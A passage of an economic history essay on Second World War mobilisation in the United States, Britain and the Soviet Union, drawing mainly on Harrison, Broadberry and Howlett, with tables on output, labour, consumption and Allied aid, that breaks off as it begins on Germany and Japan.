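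Field's figures are strong evidence against a large and general gain in factory productivity by 1948. They are weaker evidence that the war caused the decline, because nobody can observe how manufacturing would have developed without it. Productivity growth in manufacturing had already slowed from 5.1% a year in the 1920s to 3.25% between 1929 and 1941, and it might have slowed further anyway. Gordon's supporters would have to argue that the decline would have been worse without the war. Field thinks American industry mostly applied to weapons what it had learned from making cars and refrigerators between the wars, which would explain why the surge was so fast and why manufacturers learned so little from it.

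Higgs argues instead that the war contributed to the prosperity that followed because households had saved money they could not spend and the sight of factories at full production had ended the pessimism of the 1930s. As evidence, he notes that share prices rose by 37% between 1944 and 1946 while company profits were falling. The savings and optimism would help to explain why demand was so strong after the war, even without any gain in productivity.

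Studies of particular places also find that war spending had little lasting effect on income per head. Cullen and Fishback (2013), as described in the VoxEU column, found that American counties with more war spending gained population between 1939 and the 1950s, but economic activity per person changed little. Fishback and Jaworski (2016) found the same for the 1960s to 2010. Jaworski (2017) found only a small lasting rise in manufacturing in the South, where war spending had surged.

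Population growth matters to a town that wants an industry, but a place can gain people simply because others lose them. Comparisons between counties also cannot detect benefits that reached the whole country, such as cheaper aluminium or better radar.

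## Britain: war production paid for by consumers, imports and overseas assets

Britain entered the war with less idle labour than the United States. In June 1939, 6.4% of British workers were unemployed, while 17.2% of the American labour force was unemployed or on work relief that year. Britain also imported about 70% of its food. It therefore had to draw more of the resources for its war effort from consumers, existing capital and abroad.

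On Harrison's figures, British real GDP rose by 27% between 1938 and 1943, just under 5% a year, and then fell. Military spending rose from 15% of national income in 1939 to 53% in 1941.

| Year | Real GDP (1938 = 100) | Military burden | Munitions output (billion dollars at American 1944 prices) | Combat aircraft | Weight of all new aircraft (million pounds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 100 | 7% | – | – | 10 |
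| 1940 | 111 | 44% | 3.5 | 8,600 | 59 |
| 1941 | 121 | 53% | 6.5 | 13,200 | 87 |
| 1942 | 124 | 52% | 9 | 17,700 | 133 |
| 1943 | 127 | 55% | 11 | 21,200 | 185 |
| 1944 | 122 | 53% | 11 | 22,700 | 209 |

The munitions estimates are by Raymond Goldsmith, a planner at the American War Production Board. Harrison's *Resource mobilization for World War II* (1988) reproduces them and gives the burden for 1938. The aircraft weights come from Broadberry and Howlett's *Lessons Learned?* (2014) and from *The War Effort of the United Kingdom*, the Ministry of Information's wartime digest of official statistics.

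Munitions output tripled between 1940 and 1943 while GDP grew by 14%. Harrison lists 1,300 combat aircraft for 1939, but that figure covers only the last four months of the year. The 1940 figure is 6.6 times as large, or about 2.2 times as large if the 1939 figure is scaled up to a full year. As in the United States, planes became heavier. Between 1941 and 1944 the number of new aircraft rose by 32%, while their total weight rose 2.4-fold.

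### Rearmament and the crash effort of 1940

Britain began to rearm in 1935, but until March 1938 the government would not let rearmament interfere with normal trade. In 1938 the Air Ministry adopted a much larger programme. According to Ritchie's *British Military Aircraft Production, 1935-41*, it aimed to create the capacity to build 2,000 aircraft a month by the end of 1941. The programme relied partly on shadow factories. The state paid for these factories, and firms from other industries, especially car makers, managed them. In 1941 the aircraft industry delivered an average of 1,675 aircraft a month.

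In May 1940, as German armies overran France, a new Ministry of Aircraft Production under Lord Beaverbrook concentrated on the Hurricane and Spitfire fighters and three bombers, all of which factories already made in quantity. The makers of these five types could take parts, materials and workers from any other aircraft programme. Monthly deliveries of new fighters rose from 256 in April to 467 in September, according to *From Dunkirk to Pearl Harbor*, a chapter of the official history of British war production.

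Much of this increase came from drawing on existing stocks and diverting resources from other work. Turning metal into a finished aircraft normally took about six months, so factories held a large stock of half-finished work, which they now ran down. The Air Ministry had told them to devote 15–20% of their output to spare parts, but during the Battle of Britain they devoted less than 6%. Officials also took 468 machine tools from shadow factories that were preparing to build a newer engine and used them to make older ones. Ritchie concludes that such measures could not sustain the rate of expansion.

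Other gains lasted longer. Monthly output of light-alloy sheet and strip more than doubled between November 1939 and October 1940, because factories planned before the crisis came into use. The ministry also enlarged the repair organisation, which supplied nearly 40% of the Spitfires and Hurricanes that reached the air force in August and September.

The emergency delayed the new heavy bombers because the ministry had largely suspended their production. Factories delivered 41 of them in 1940 and 498 in 1941. The official history treats the disruption as brief, since planners were restoring the suspended types within two months. It attributes the later delays more to unreliable engines, development problems and German bombing, which forced factories to disperse. This seems fair, because the delays lasted well into 1942.

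In October 1940 the ministry planned to reach 2,782 aircraft a month by December 1941, but deliveries averaged only 2,205 a month even in 1944. Each new programme lowered the targets for the coming months and raised those for later ones, so the planned total stayed the same.

### Moving the workers

At first the industry mainly lacked skilled workers and machine tools. British machine tool output rose from under 20,000 in 1935 to nearly 100,000 in 1942, and Britain imported more than 33,000 from the United States in 1940 alone. As these shortages eased, the total number of workers became the limit on production. The next table uses official statistics from *From Pearl Harbor to Normandy*, part of another British official history.

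| Workers in Great Britain (million) | June 1939 | June 1941 | June 1943 | June 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed forces, police and civil defence | 0.56 | 3.77 | 5.09 | 5.25 |
| Metals, engineering, vehicles, shipbuilding and chemicals | 3.11 | 4.24 | 5.23 | 5.01 |
| Farming, mining, transport, utilities and government | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.03 | 5.10 |
| Consumer goods, building, shops and other services | 10.13 | 8.28 | 6.86 | 6.57 |
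| Unemployed | 1.27 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Total | 19.75 | 21.33 | 22.29 | 22.01 |

Between June 1939 and June 1943, the number of people with a job or in uniform rose by 3.7 million, or 20%. About 1.2 million of the 3.7 million had been unemployed, and most of the rest were women new to the workforce. The figures exclude private domestic servants, so a maid who went to work in a factory counts as an addition.

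The forces and civil defence took 4.5 million people, which shrank the civilian workforce from 17.9 to 17.1 million. War industry could therefore grow only by taking workers from other employers. Consumer industries, building and services lost 3.3 million people, nearly a third of their workforce.

The number of manufacturing workers making supplies for the forces rose fourfold, from 1.27 to 5.12 million. The Ministry of Information put monthly munitions output in early 1944 at about six times its level when the war began. Most of this increase came from having a larger share of manufacturing workers make military supplies, since on these figures output per worker rose by only about half. Part of the rise in output per worker came from longer hours, as the average week for men in munitions industries rose from 48 to 54 hours.

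The government used several methods to move workers. It limited the quantities of consumer goods that manufacturers could supply, which left many of their workers without enough to do. Under a policy called concentration, it moved an industry's remaining production into fewer factories, which ran at full capacity. Concentration freed 61 million square feet of factory space and about 256,000 workers, according to Broadberry and Howlett. The space was valuable, but the workers were only a small part of the 3.3 million who left these industries.

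Officials could also order people into particular jobs, though they preferred volunteers. By 1944, 90% of single women aged 18 to 40 were in the forces, full-time civil defence or industry.

From December 1942 ministers divided up the workforce through a manpower budget, much as American officials rationed metals. They compared how many people departments asked for with how many were available, and decided which programmes to cut. British officials also rationed steel with tickets, but sometimes issued tickets for more steel than the mills could supply.

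### Keynes's plan, taxes and rationing

War work raised people's earnings while the shops had less to sell. By the end of 1943 manual workers' average weekly earnings were 79% higher than in October 1938, and consumer prices were 47% above their 1938 level. At those prices a typical worker could have bought about a fifth more than before the war if the goods had been available.

John Maynard Keynes argued in *How to Pay for the War* that the Treasury should first estimate national income, instead of starting, as it did, from how much tax people would tolerate. It should then subtract what the war required and compare the remainder with what households would try to spend. He called the difference the inflationary gap. Suppose households have £100 after tax and want to save £10, but only £75 worth of goods are left for them. They will try to spend £90, so the gap is £15, and prices will rise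 by 20% if the government does nothing. Keynes wanted to close the gap with higher taxes, part of which the state would return after the war as deferred pay.

By the 1941 budget, the standard rate of income tax had reached 50%, double the rate in 1937/38. The number of people who paid it rose from 4 million before the war to 13 million. Taxes of all kinds took 21% of personal income in 1938 and 29% in 1943, but revenue in 1943 still covered only 52% of central government spending. Much of the rest came from private savings, which rose from £351 million in 1938 to £1,749 million in 1943. Most of this saving was legally voluntary, but people could do little else with the money.

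Rationing stopped consumers from spending their money on scarce goods. In the First World War, Britain did not introduce national rationing until 1918. Officials learned from this and had 50 million ration books ready in September 1939. At first each person could buy a fixed amount of each rationed food. From 1941 a points system gave people some choice among tinned and dried foods. In 1944 each person had 24 points a month. A small tin of spam took 11, a pound of treacle 8 and a pound of prunes 6, so buying all three took one point more than the monthly allowance. Shoppers also had to pay for the food with money.

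The Utility schemes reduced the labour and materials that factories used for the civilian goods they still made. Manufacturers produced clothes and furniture to official specifications, with plain designs and controlled prices. Only people with permits, such as newly married couples and families who had lost their homes to bombs, could buy new furniture.

Between 1939 and 1945 the money supply roughly doubled, but retail prices rose by only about 50%. Broadberry and Howlett cite research that credits taxes, government bonds and ration coupons with limiting inflation. Subsidies on food and other essentials, which cost £190 million in 1943, also held down the prices people noticed most.

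### What consumers gave up

The official history gives consumption by category at constant prices:

| Consumer spending (million pounds at 1938 prices) | 1938 | 1943 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1,287 | 1,061 | –18% |
| Clothing | 446 | 247 | –45% |
| Household goods | 288 | 107 | –63% |
| Private motoring | 127 | 8 | –94% |
| Rent, fuel and light | 688 | 685 | 0% |
| Alcohol and tobacco | 462 | 474 | +3% |
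| Travel and entertainment | 227 | 275 | +21% |
| Goods issued to the armed forces | 17 | 136 | +700% |
| All consumption, including items not listed | 4,288 | 3,591 | –16% |

Total consumption in Britain fell by a sixth, or by a fifth excluding goods issued to the forces, while in the United States it rose slightly after 1941. The cuts were deepest for goods that people already owned and could keep using, such as coats, saucepans and cars. Quality also got worse, which the figures do not capture. Food spending fell partly because the government was feeding millions of soldiers.

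Broadberry and Howlett's figures suggest that lower consumption paid for about a quarter of the increase in British government spending between 1938 and 1943. With 1938 GDP set at 100, GDP rose to 127 and government spending rose from 13.5 to about 63, an increase of about 50. Higher output supplied 27 of this, lower consumption 13, and lower investment and resources from abroad the remaining 10. By 1944 Britain's buildings and machinery were wearing out faster than the country replaced them, by an amount equal to 6% of national income.

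People ate less of what they liked, but few went hungry. Bread, potatoes and other vegetables were never short enough to ration, and they replaced some of the meat, fats and sugar. The Ministry of Information claimed that the nutritive value of the food supply fell only slightly between 1938 and 1943 and that the country stayed healthy. The ministry's job was to present the war effort in a good light, so its claim about health is weak evidence by itself. But it is plausible, especially for the poor, many of whom had eaten badly before the war. *How hungry were the poor in late 1930s Britain?* (Gazeley, Newell and colleagues, 2022) found that households with an unemployed head got about 20% less energy from their diets than working households. The war gave nearly all such people jobs, and rationing reserved a share of scarce foods for them at controlled prices.

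Shares were less equal in practice than under the official rations. People with money could buy on the black market or eat in restaurants, and people with gardens could exchange their egg ration for feed and keep hens. Official statistics omit illegal sales, so nobody knows exactly how large they were. Historians generally think rationing worked better in Britain than elsewhere. Some credit public spirit, while Geofrey Mills and Hugh Rockoff mainly credit the large staff and legal powers that Britain devoted to enforcement.

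### Ships, Lend-Lease and overseas assets

Submarines and the needs of the forces left fewer ships for imports. Britain imported 55 million tons of dry cargo a year before the war, but only 22.9 million in 1942. To save shipping space, officials bought finished steel instead of iron ore and almost stopped importing animal feed. Farmers ploughed up seven million acres of grassland. Between 1939 and 1943 the grain harvest rose by 81% and the potato harvest by 96%, while home meat production fell by 36%. An acre of wheat or potatoes feeds many more people than an acre of pasture, so the switch saved far more shipping than replacing the lost meat would have required.

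Britain also had to pay for its imports. By the start of 1941 it had spent its reserves of gold and dollars, partly on American aircraft and machine tools. Lend-Lease solved this problem, but the aid arrived slowly. The British Empire received $1.1 billion in 1941 and $10.8 billion in 1944. The military burden had already reached 53% before much of the aid came. In 1941 Britain covered the difference by selling overseas assets and running up debts, which together equalled 12% of its national income.

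Over the whole war the United Kingdom received $27 billion of Lend-Lease aid, about half of it military stores, and gave the United States $5.7 billion in return. The aid it received was worth £6.7 billion at the official exchange rate of $4.03 to the pound. British statisticians valued it at £5 billion because they converted weapons at $7 to the pound, presumably on the grounds that British factories could have made similar weapons more cheaply than the official rate implied.

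Lend-Lease also freed British workers, because it allowed Britain to let exports other than munitions fall to 29% of their 1938 volume by 1943. The number of people making goods for export fell from 990,000 to 252,000. This released nearly three times as many workers as the concentration of civilian industry did.

To help pay for the war, Britain had by June 1945 sold £1.1 billion of overseas investments and taken on an additional £2.9 billion of debt to other countries. The £4 billion total equals 85% of Britain's national income in 1938, though the total is in wartime prices. Broadberry and Howlett estimate that Britain lost 18.6% of its prewar physical and overseas wealth, including bombed buildings and sunken ships.

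### Why output stopped growing

British GDP peaked in 1943 and fell by 4% in 1944. By mid-1943 hardly anyone was unemployed, and the workforce had stopped growing. Over the next twelve months the workforce shrank by nearly 300,000, while the armed forces gained 200,000. The munitions industries lost about 220,000 workers, and the men who remained were already working 54 hours a week. Goldsmith estimates that munitions output was the same in 1944 as in 1943.

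From then on, planners could expand one weapons programme only by taking workers from another. Annual output of tanks and self-propelled guns fell from 8,600 in 1942 to 4,600 in 1944, and that of machine guns from 284,000 to 125,000. Over the same period, factories more than doubled their output of heavy bombers. The Ministry of Information said that output of many army weapons fell because labour and factories had moved to aircraft. It also fell because the army had received much of the equipment it needed.

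The effects of the labour shortage are clearer in coal, because demand remained high. Output fell from 231 million tons in 1939 to 193 million in 1944, partly because experienced miners had joined the forces. Poor labour relations and shortages of machinery and timber also contributed.

Britain could still obtain more weapons from the United States. Lend-Lease munitions for the United Kingdom rose from $2.8 billion in 1943 to $3.8 billion in 1944.

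## The Soviet Union: weapons output soared while the economy shrank

Before the war the Soviet economy was about the size of Britain's but had to support more than three times as many people, so it had much less left over after meeting basic needs. Germany invaded in June 1941, and by late 1942 its armies had taken territory that was home to about 85 million of the Soviet Union's roughly 197 million people before the war. Yet Soviet factories made far more weapons in 1942 than in any year of peace.

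Harrison estimated Soviet GNP for these years from more than 250 series on the physical output of farm and factory products, and valued it at 1937 prices. Each sector's figure in the table is its value added, the value of its output minus the cost of the materials and services it bought from others.

| Billion rubles at 1937 prices | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence industry | 10.5 | 16.8 | 38.7 | 47.8 | 52.3 |
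| Annual multiplier | – | 1.6x | 2.3x | 1.2x | 1.1x |
| Armed forces | 7.9 | 11.1 | 17.4 | 18.2 | 18.7 |
| Civilian industry | 64.5 | 56.5 | 26.1 | 27.8 | 32.6 |
| Agriculture | 69.9 | 44.1 | 27.4 | 30.5 | 45.1 |
| Everything else | 101.0 | 90.3 | 57.1 | 61.1 | 71.6 |
| GNP | 253.9 | 218.7 | 166.8 | 185.4 | 220.3 |

Between 1940 and 1942, output fell by about 60% in both civilian industry and agriculture, and by 70% in construction. Most of the growth in weapons output came within eighteen months of the German invasion. *Industrial mobilisation for World War II* (Harrison, 2000) reports that war production in the last quarter of 1942 was already within 5% of its wartime peak.

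The Soviet defence industry's value added grew fivefold between 1940 and 1944. Harrison also gives a fourfold rise, based on counts of weapons weighted at prewar prices. His munitions index in *The Volume Of Soviet Munitions Output, 1937-1944* shows the same fourfold rise, with output in 1944 at 10 to 11 times its 1937 rate. The fivefold and fourfold figures can both be right, because a tank's price includes the steel and parts that the factory bought. If factories wasted less steel, their value added would grow faster than their output of tanks. The growth rates below use value added because it is the better measure for comparing the industry with GNP or with its workforce. The fourfold figure is closer to the increase in weapons that reached the army.

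Harrison's counts of individual weapons show different patterns.

| Thousands | 1941 (six months) | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks and self-propelled guns | 4.8 | 24.4 | 24.1 | 29.0 |
| Combat aircraft | 8.2 | 21.7 | 29.9 | 33.2 |
| Guns | 30 | 127 | 130 | 122 |
| Mortars | 42 | 230 | 69 | 7 |

Monthly Soviet tank production rose about 2.5-fold between late 1941 and 1942 and then levelled off, while aircraft output kept growing. Factories made huge numbers of mortars in 1942 but had almost stopped making them by 1944. In 1942 the Soviet Union built nearly as many tanks as the United States, which made 27,000 with an economy more than four times as large.

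### What rearmament had prepared

The surge started from a large base. The military burden was already 17% in 1940, and the defence industry's output was 2.5 times its 1937 level. The industry's share of industrial investment had risen from about 3% in 1928/29 to more than 30% in the 1941 plan. The state had also placed weapons orders with many civilian factories, so they could convert quickly when war came.

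The weapons the Soviet Union built before the German invasion were a poor investment. Harrison (2008), in *Industry and the Economy*, reports that Soviet factories built nearly 30,000 tanks and more than 40,000 military aircraft between 1930 and 1940. A large share of the stock that the army held in June 1941 proved unusable or fell to the Germans almost at once. Many of the new arms factories also stood in the path of the invasion.

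The experience of making these weapons was more useful. In the mid-1930s the government forced defence factories to adopt mass production with standard, interchangeable parts. Many engineers resisted because they were used to improving a design as they went along. Their changes kept interrupting production, and a pin from one factory might not fit a socket from another. The government overcame this resistance only shortly before the war.

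Harrison concludes that mass production was the main explanation partly by ruling out others. Soviet industry had no more workers than Germany's before the war, its workers produced considerably less, and its mobilisation plans were not obviously better. This reasoning works only if all the plausible explanations were considered, but the fall in labour and costs per weapon is direct evidence for mass production.

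### Moving the factories east

Soviet war planners assumed the army would hold the frontier, so nobody had planned to move factories away from it. On the second day of the war, Stalin told the managers of the Kirov tank factory in Leningrad to look into moving to the Urals. On the third day, he ordered the country's main rolling mill for tank armour moved and set up a committee to organise a general evacuation.

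By the end of 1941 the committee had evacuated more than 1,500 enterprises, and a smaller wave followed in 1942. Nearly half of these plants went to the Urals. Most of the others went to the Volga, western Siberia, Kazakhstan or central Asia. The evacuated equipment filled about a million railway wagons and, on a rough estimate, may have made up an eighth of Soviet industry's assets.

Some plants restarted quickly. The Kharkov tractor factory left in October 1941 and was delivering tanks again after seven weeks. In Chelyabinsk, managers needed a heavy press to stamp parts for tank turrets. Vasilii Emelyanov, the official in charge, recalled that installing one would have taken four to six months in peacetime. The managers put camp beds beside the work so that it never had to stop, and the press was running within a fortnight. Other factories stood idle until the end of 1942 or later because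 they had nobody to operate them.

The evacuation saved capacity that Germany would otherwise have captured but added none, so it cannot by itself explain why output rose above the prewar level. It also created shortages, because the Urals and Siberia lacked the housing, power and railways for so many relocated factories.

### More weapons from each worker

Soviet statisticians did not publish employment figures for the defence industry, so Harrison inferred them from weapon prices and costs. He writes that employment grew by less than 50% between 1940 and 1944, but his tables show a rise from 1.8 to 2.9 million workers, or about 60%. The tables are the better source because their figures for output, workers and output per worker are consistent.

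On those figures, value added per worker tripled, from 6,019 rubles in 1940 to 18,135 in 1944. Most of the gain came by 1942, when the industry had about 1.6 times as many workers as in 1940 and each produced 2.3 times as much, which together account for the 3.7-fold rise in output. In American shipyards between 1942 and 1943, by contrast, hiring contributed more to growth than increases in output per worker did.

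Harrison attributes the improvement largely to long production runs of few models, which let factories use materials, workers and machines more efficiently. By 1943 the average weapon cost three-fifths as much to make as in 1940. The saving was real, because the hours of work needed to make a T-34 tank, a Pe-2 bomber and a rifle also fell.

Some of the gain was probably a recovery from unusually poor performance. Output per hour in Soviet industry as a whole fell by 20% between 1939 and 1941, although no separate figures exist for defence plants before 1940. The wartime estimates are also per worker rather than per hour, so longer working days presumably explain part of the gain.

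Outside the defence industry, output per worker fell between 1940 and 1942. It dropped by 18% in civilian industry, 20% in agriculture and more than half in construction. The army took men, horses and machinery from the farms. One woman from a collective farm near Moscow recalled that eight or ten women would harness themselves together to pull a plough.

### War work beyond the weapons factories

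The number of workers in weapons factories greatly understates the labour that the war took, because it leaves out indirect work such as making steel for tanks and bread for soldiers. Estimates of the share of the working population in the armed forces or in war work in 1942 range from 35% to 52%, depending on how much of this indirect work they include.

The lowest figure uses a British classification that counts the armed forces and the munitions industries. Soviet planners counted direct military requirements and some of the inputs to them, which raises the share to 45%. Harrison gets 52% from an input-output table, which records how much each industry buys from every other. The table let him count the miners whose coal went into the steel for a tank, as well as the workers who assembled the tank.

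The working population fell from 86.8 million in 1940 to 54.7 million in 1942. The forces and the weapons factories together gained 7 million people, while employment elsewhere fell by about 39 million. The other 32 million were no longer in the Soviet workforce. Most were presumably in occupied territory, and others were dead or prisoners. The fall in GNP therefore came largely from the invasion and partly from moving labour into the war effort. A country that kept its territory could probably have achieved a similar surge with a much smaller fall in total output.

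### Cheap weapons and expensive food

While mass production made weapons cheaper, food became extremely scarce. State shops sold rationed food at controlled prices. Collective farmers could also sell produce from their own plots in urban markets, at whatever price people would pay.

| Prices (1940 = 100) | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 66 | 61 | 59 |
| State shops, without alcohol and tobacco | 109 | 114 | 122 |
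| State shops, all goods | 129 | 148 | 175 |
| Farm markets | 560 | 1,020 | 820 |

Between 1940 and 1943 the price of food in farm markets rose about 17-fold relative to the price of weapons. Prices in state shops rose far less, but the shops had little to sell. In 1943 the total quantity of goods sold to consumers in shops and markets was 36% of the 1940 level.

These prices are why the official figure for defence's share of net material product in 1942 is 38% at current prices but 57% at prewar prices. At current prices, defence spending rose by 91% between 1940 and 1942, while net material product fell by 15%. At prewar prices, defence spending rose by 131% and net material product fell by 39%.

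Harrison's own figure of 61% is also at prewar prices, but it measures defence as a share of GNP, which includes services. The figure at current prices is uncertain. Another set of official budget and output figures implies about 33% for 1942.

In peacetime the government had relied heavily on a tax on goods in the shops, and during the war there were few such goods to tax. Taxes covered only about half of its wartime spending. It made up the difference partly by selling war bonds, charging Soviet users for goods that the Allies had supplied free, and printing money. The amount of cash in circulation tripled. Much of it ended up with peasants who sold food in the towns. They had so little to buy that in 1942 they saved nearly two-fifths of their cash income. In 1947 Stalin wiped out most of these savings through a currency reform.

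### Food, hunger and forced labour

In the First World War, Russian factories switched from making goods for peasants to making weapons, so peasants had less reason to sell their grain. The towns went hungry, and the economy and then the state collapsed. Stalin forced peasants into collective farms from 1930, partly so that the government could take its share of the harvest before the peasants took theirs. Millions died in the famine that followed. During the Second World War, the collective farms let the state take a larger share of the grain harvest every year than it had taken in 1940. This greatly helped such a poor country sustain a military burden of 61%.

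There was still not enough food. Official rations covered about half the population, mainly soldiers and state employees, and bread supplied 80–90% of the rations' calories. Only a privileged minority of essential workers could live on the ration alone. Everyone else had to grow food, buy it in farm markets or get it illegally. People sold their ration cards, and officials stole from the stores they managed.

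Harrison estimates that household consumption per worker was lowest in 1943, at about three-fifths of its 1940 level, and recovered to four-fifths in 1944. A cut of this size was much more dangerous than it would have been in Britain or the United States, because Soviet consumption had been far lower before the war and rearmament had already reduced it by 1940.

The civilian death rate, apparently excluding deaths from enemy action, rose from 18 per thousand in 1940 to 24 in 1942. About a million people died of hunger and related causes in besieged Leningrad. Harrison roughly estimates that at least 2,000 civilians died prematurely on an average day in 1942, along with 9,000 soldiers. An official Russian commission later put total war deaths at 26.6 million, but the true figure may be closer to 24 million if some of the people counted as dead had emigrated.

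Most of these deaths resulted from the German invasion and occupation, not from putting weapons production first. The civilian deaths from hunger and disease behind the front are a better indication of the harm done by that priority, although the loss of farmland would have caused hunger under any policy.

The state also relied on coercion, sending hundreds of thousands of people to prisons and labour camps for leaving war jobs without permission. But prisoners built few weapons. Of 853,000 workers the state sent to the defence industry in 1942, only 68,000 were forced labourers. The camps and penal settlements held up to 3 million people, who mostly worked in construction, logging, mining and farming. In 1942 one in five Gulag prisoners died of hunger, cold and overwork.

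### Did mobilisation go too far in 1942?

Harrison argues that the Soviet Union put so much into the war in 1942 that it came close to economic collapse. Output of steel and fuel, which weapons factories could not run without, fell as steeply as output of consumer goods. Investment was too low to replace the machinery and buildings that wore out. Harrison thought in 1988 that the economy could not have kept this up for more than a year, but later wrote of a few more months.

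Harrison (2005), in *The USSR and Total War*, defines two minimum levels of spending: the military spending needed to replace lost soldiers and weapons, and the civilian spending needed to keep people alive and maintain the country's buildings and machines. He conjectures that Soviet output in 1942 could not cover both. The government spent more than the military minimum, so the army grew while the population and the stock of buildings and machines shrank.

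If this is right, "excessive" means that the mobilisation could not last, not that Stalin should have ordered fewer tanks. An army that did not replace its losses might have been defeated within months. Harrison says that the government could not give civilian industry serious priority while the army was retreating. Planning became more orderly in 1943, but he sees this as a result of military success and foreign aid, not their cause.

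He also models how a war economy collapses. Each person chooses whether to serve the war effort or steal from it. As more people steal, output falls and defeat becomes more likely, so the reward for loyalty falls. The reward for theft is high when few people steal, because there is plenty to take, but it falls as goods run out and the police catch more thieves. It rises again when defeat looks certain, because a thief can then hope to keep stolen property under the new rulers.

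The model has two stable outcomes. Either a minority steals and the war effort survives, or everyone deserts it. Past a tipping point between these outcomes, each desertion encourages more. Losing territory brought the Soviet Union closer to that point because the state had less to reward loyalty with. Stalin discouraged desertion with brutal punishments, and Hitler offered ordinary Russians almost nothing for changing sides.

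Some people did prepare for defeat. Crowds looted public property in Moscow in October 1941, and there were widespread reports of peasants secretly agreeing how to divide up the collective fields before the Germans arrived. The model gives a reasonable account of why a war economy might hold together under great strain and then collapse suddenly. But nobody has measured the rewards it depends on, and Harrison accepts that it is impossible to calculate how close the economy was to collapse in 1942.

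### How aid eased the pressure

British and American aid, which the statistics record as net imports, equalled about 5% of Soviet GNP in 1942 and 10% in 1943 and 1944. The table adds this aid to GNP and subtracts defence spending to show what remained for all civilian uses, including investment.

| Billion rubles at 1937 prices | 1940 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNP | 253.9 | 166.8 | 185.4 | 220.3 |
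| Net imports | 0.0 | 7.8 | 19.0 | 22.9 |
| Defence spending | 43.9 | 101.4 | 113.2 | 117.2 |
| Left for civilian uses | 210.0 | 73.2 | 91.2 | 126.0 |

The resources left for civilian uses fell by 65% between 1940 and 1942. In 1943 defence spending rose by 12 billion rubles and net imports by 11 billion, so aid covered nearly all of the extra defence spending. Almost all the growth in domestic output could go to civilian uses. Without any imports, the same defence spending would have left 72 billion rubles for civilian uses, slightly less than in 1942.

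Households did not benefit at first, because investment took much of the increase. The relief is clearer in the labour figures. The share of the working population in the forces or war work fell from 52% in 1942 to 42% in 1943 on the input-output measure, which leaves out work that imports made unnecessary.

Soviet factories made most of the army's weapons throughout the war. Harrison estimates that imports supplied up to a fifth of its tanks in 1942 and up to a quarter of its aircraft in late 1943. The army came to rely more on foreign trucks, fuel, tinned food, radios and field telephones, including a million miles of American telephone cable. Measuring these imports as a share of GNP may understate their value, since Soviet industry would have struggled to make such goods quickly.

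Harrison's conclusion that collapse was near in 1942, and would have been nearer without Allied aid, fits the evidence better than Stalin's stronger claim. According to Nikita Khrushchev's memoirs, Stalin said several times that the country would have lost the war without aid. This is hard to test, but the Red Army stopped the German advance at Stalingrad in the winter of 1942–43, before the largest deliveries, which is a reason not to give aid all the credit.

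### How reliable are the figures?

Soviet managers had good reason to exaggerate their output, because their superiors judged them by it. They could count defective goods, or charge more for a slightly altered product, and the higher price then appeared in the statistics as extra output. Harrison finds that officials seldom invented figures outright, though they often kept embarrassing ones secret. He finds no evidence that they systematically kept a second, more accurate set for themselves.

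Soviet wartime statistics understated both the fall in civilian output and the growth in military output, so the shift from one to the other looked smaller than it was. Hidden price rises concealed part of the civilian decline. In the defence industry, new and better weapons were often cheaper than old ones, so statistics based on value missed much of the growth. Harrison (1990), in *The Volume of Soviet Munitions Output, 1937–1945*, concludes that the official munitions index followed values rather than quantities and grossly understated real growth. Official figures put defence output in 1944 at 2.5 times its 1940 level, while his physical counts put it at four times.

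Physical counts are more trustworthy because false reporting of quantities was a crime and customers could complain about missing goods. They are still imperfect, especially for machinery, whose quality varies. Estimates of total output are less certain than weapon counts because they also require prices and information about services. Harrison had earlier used American studies from the 1960s to estimate that national income fell by 43% between 1940 and 1942. He lowered the estimate to about a third after seeing archival evidence.

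Harrison's later works rely on the same reconstruction, so their agreement with it does not independently confirm it. The original statistical supplement to his munitions index no longer exists, though he has published a spreadsheet printout that underlay it in *Soviet Munitions Output*. The exact multiples could therefore change, but only an enormous revision would overturn the picture of soaring weapons output and a collapsing civilian economy.

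### The lasting loss

The war destroyed at least a quarter of the country's physical assets. Harrison estimates that the country also lost 18–19% of its human capital, valuing people at what it would have cost to replace them. In 1945, even with the whole prewar territory back under Soviet control, GNP was still 18% below its 1940 level. A famine after the war killed between 1 and 1.5 million people.

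Estimates of the longer-term damage depend on the measure. Harrison finds a persistent loss equal to about 11% of prewar GNP per head. He can attribute less than a quarter of it to lost capital, lost people and changes in the number of dependants. His figures for output per worker instead suggest a slow recovery, with half of the loss gone after nine or ten years and about 90% by the mid-1970s. Breaks in the data make it hard to choose between the two results.

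Much of this loss came from the invasion and would have occurred even if the country had made fewer weapons. But the weapons programme also burdened the economy after the war. The government kept its new arms plants in the Urals and Siberia, and for decades defence took a much larger share of Soviet output than it did in the main NATO countries.

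## Germany and Japan: late surges with almost no growth in total output

Germany and Japan multiplied their weapons output while their economies hardly changed. Between 1941 and 1944, German combat aircraft output rose fourfold while GDP rose by 6%, and Japanese aircraft output rose 6.6-fold while GDP fell by 4%.

The table combines Harrison's figures with Goldsmith's munitions estimates.

| | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | 1944 relative to 1941 |
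|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany: real GDP (billion dollars at 1990 prices) | 412 | 417 | 426 | 437 | 1.06x |
| Germany: military burden | 52% | 64% | 70% | about 75% | 1.4x |
| Germany: munitions (billion dollars at American 1944 prices) | 6 | 8.5 | 13.5 | 17 | 2.8x |
| Germany: combat aircraft | 8,400 | 11,600 | 19,300 | 34,100 | 4.1x |
| Germany: tanks and self-propelled guns | 3,800 | 6,200 | 10,700 | 18,300 | 4.8x |
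| Japan: real GDP | 196 | 197 | 194 | 189 | 0.96x |
| Japan: military burden | 27% | 33% | 43% | 76% | 2.8x |
| Japan: munitions | 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 | 3.0x |
| Japan: combat aircraft | 3,200 | 6,300 | 13,400 | 21,000 | 6.6x |
| Japan: tanks and self-propelled guns | 1,000 | 1,200 | 800 | 400 | 0.4x |
| Japan: major warships | 49 | 68 | 122 | 248 | 5.1x |

Multiplying the military's share of GDP by GDP gives a rough measure of real military spending. In Japan this rose 2.7-fold, so the shift of output to the military can account for nearly all of the threefold rise in munitions. In Germany it rose only about 1.5-fold, while munitions output rose 2.8-fold. Germany must therefore have moved resources into weapons from other military uses, made weapons more efficiently, or both. Historians have argued since 1945 about how much of the rise came from efficiency and who deserves the credit.

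### A high burden and few weapons

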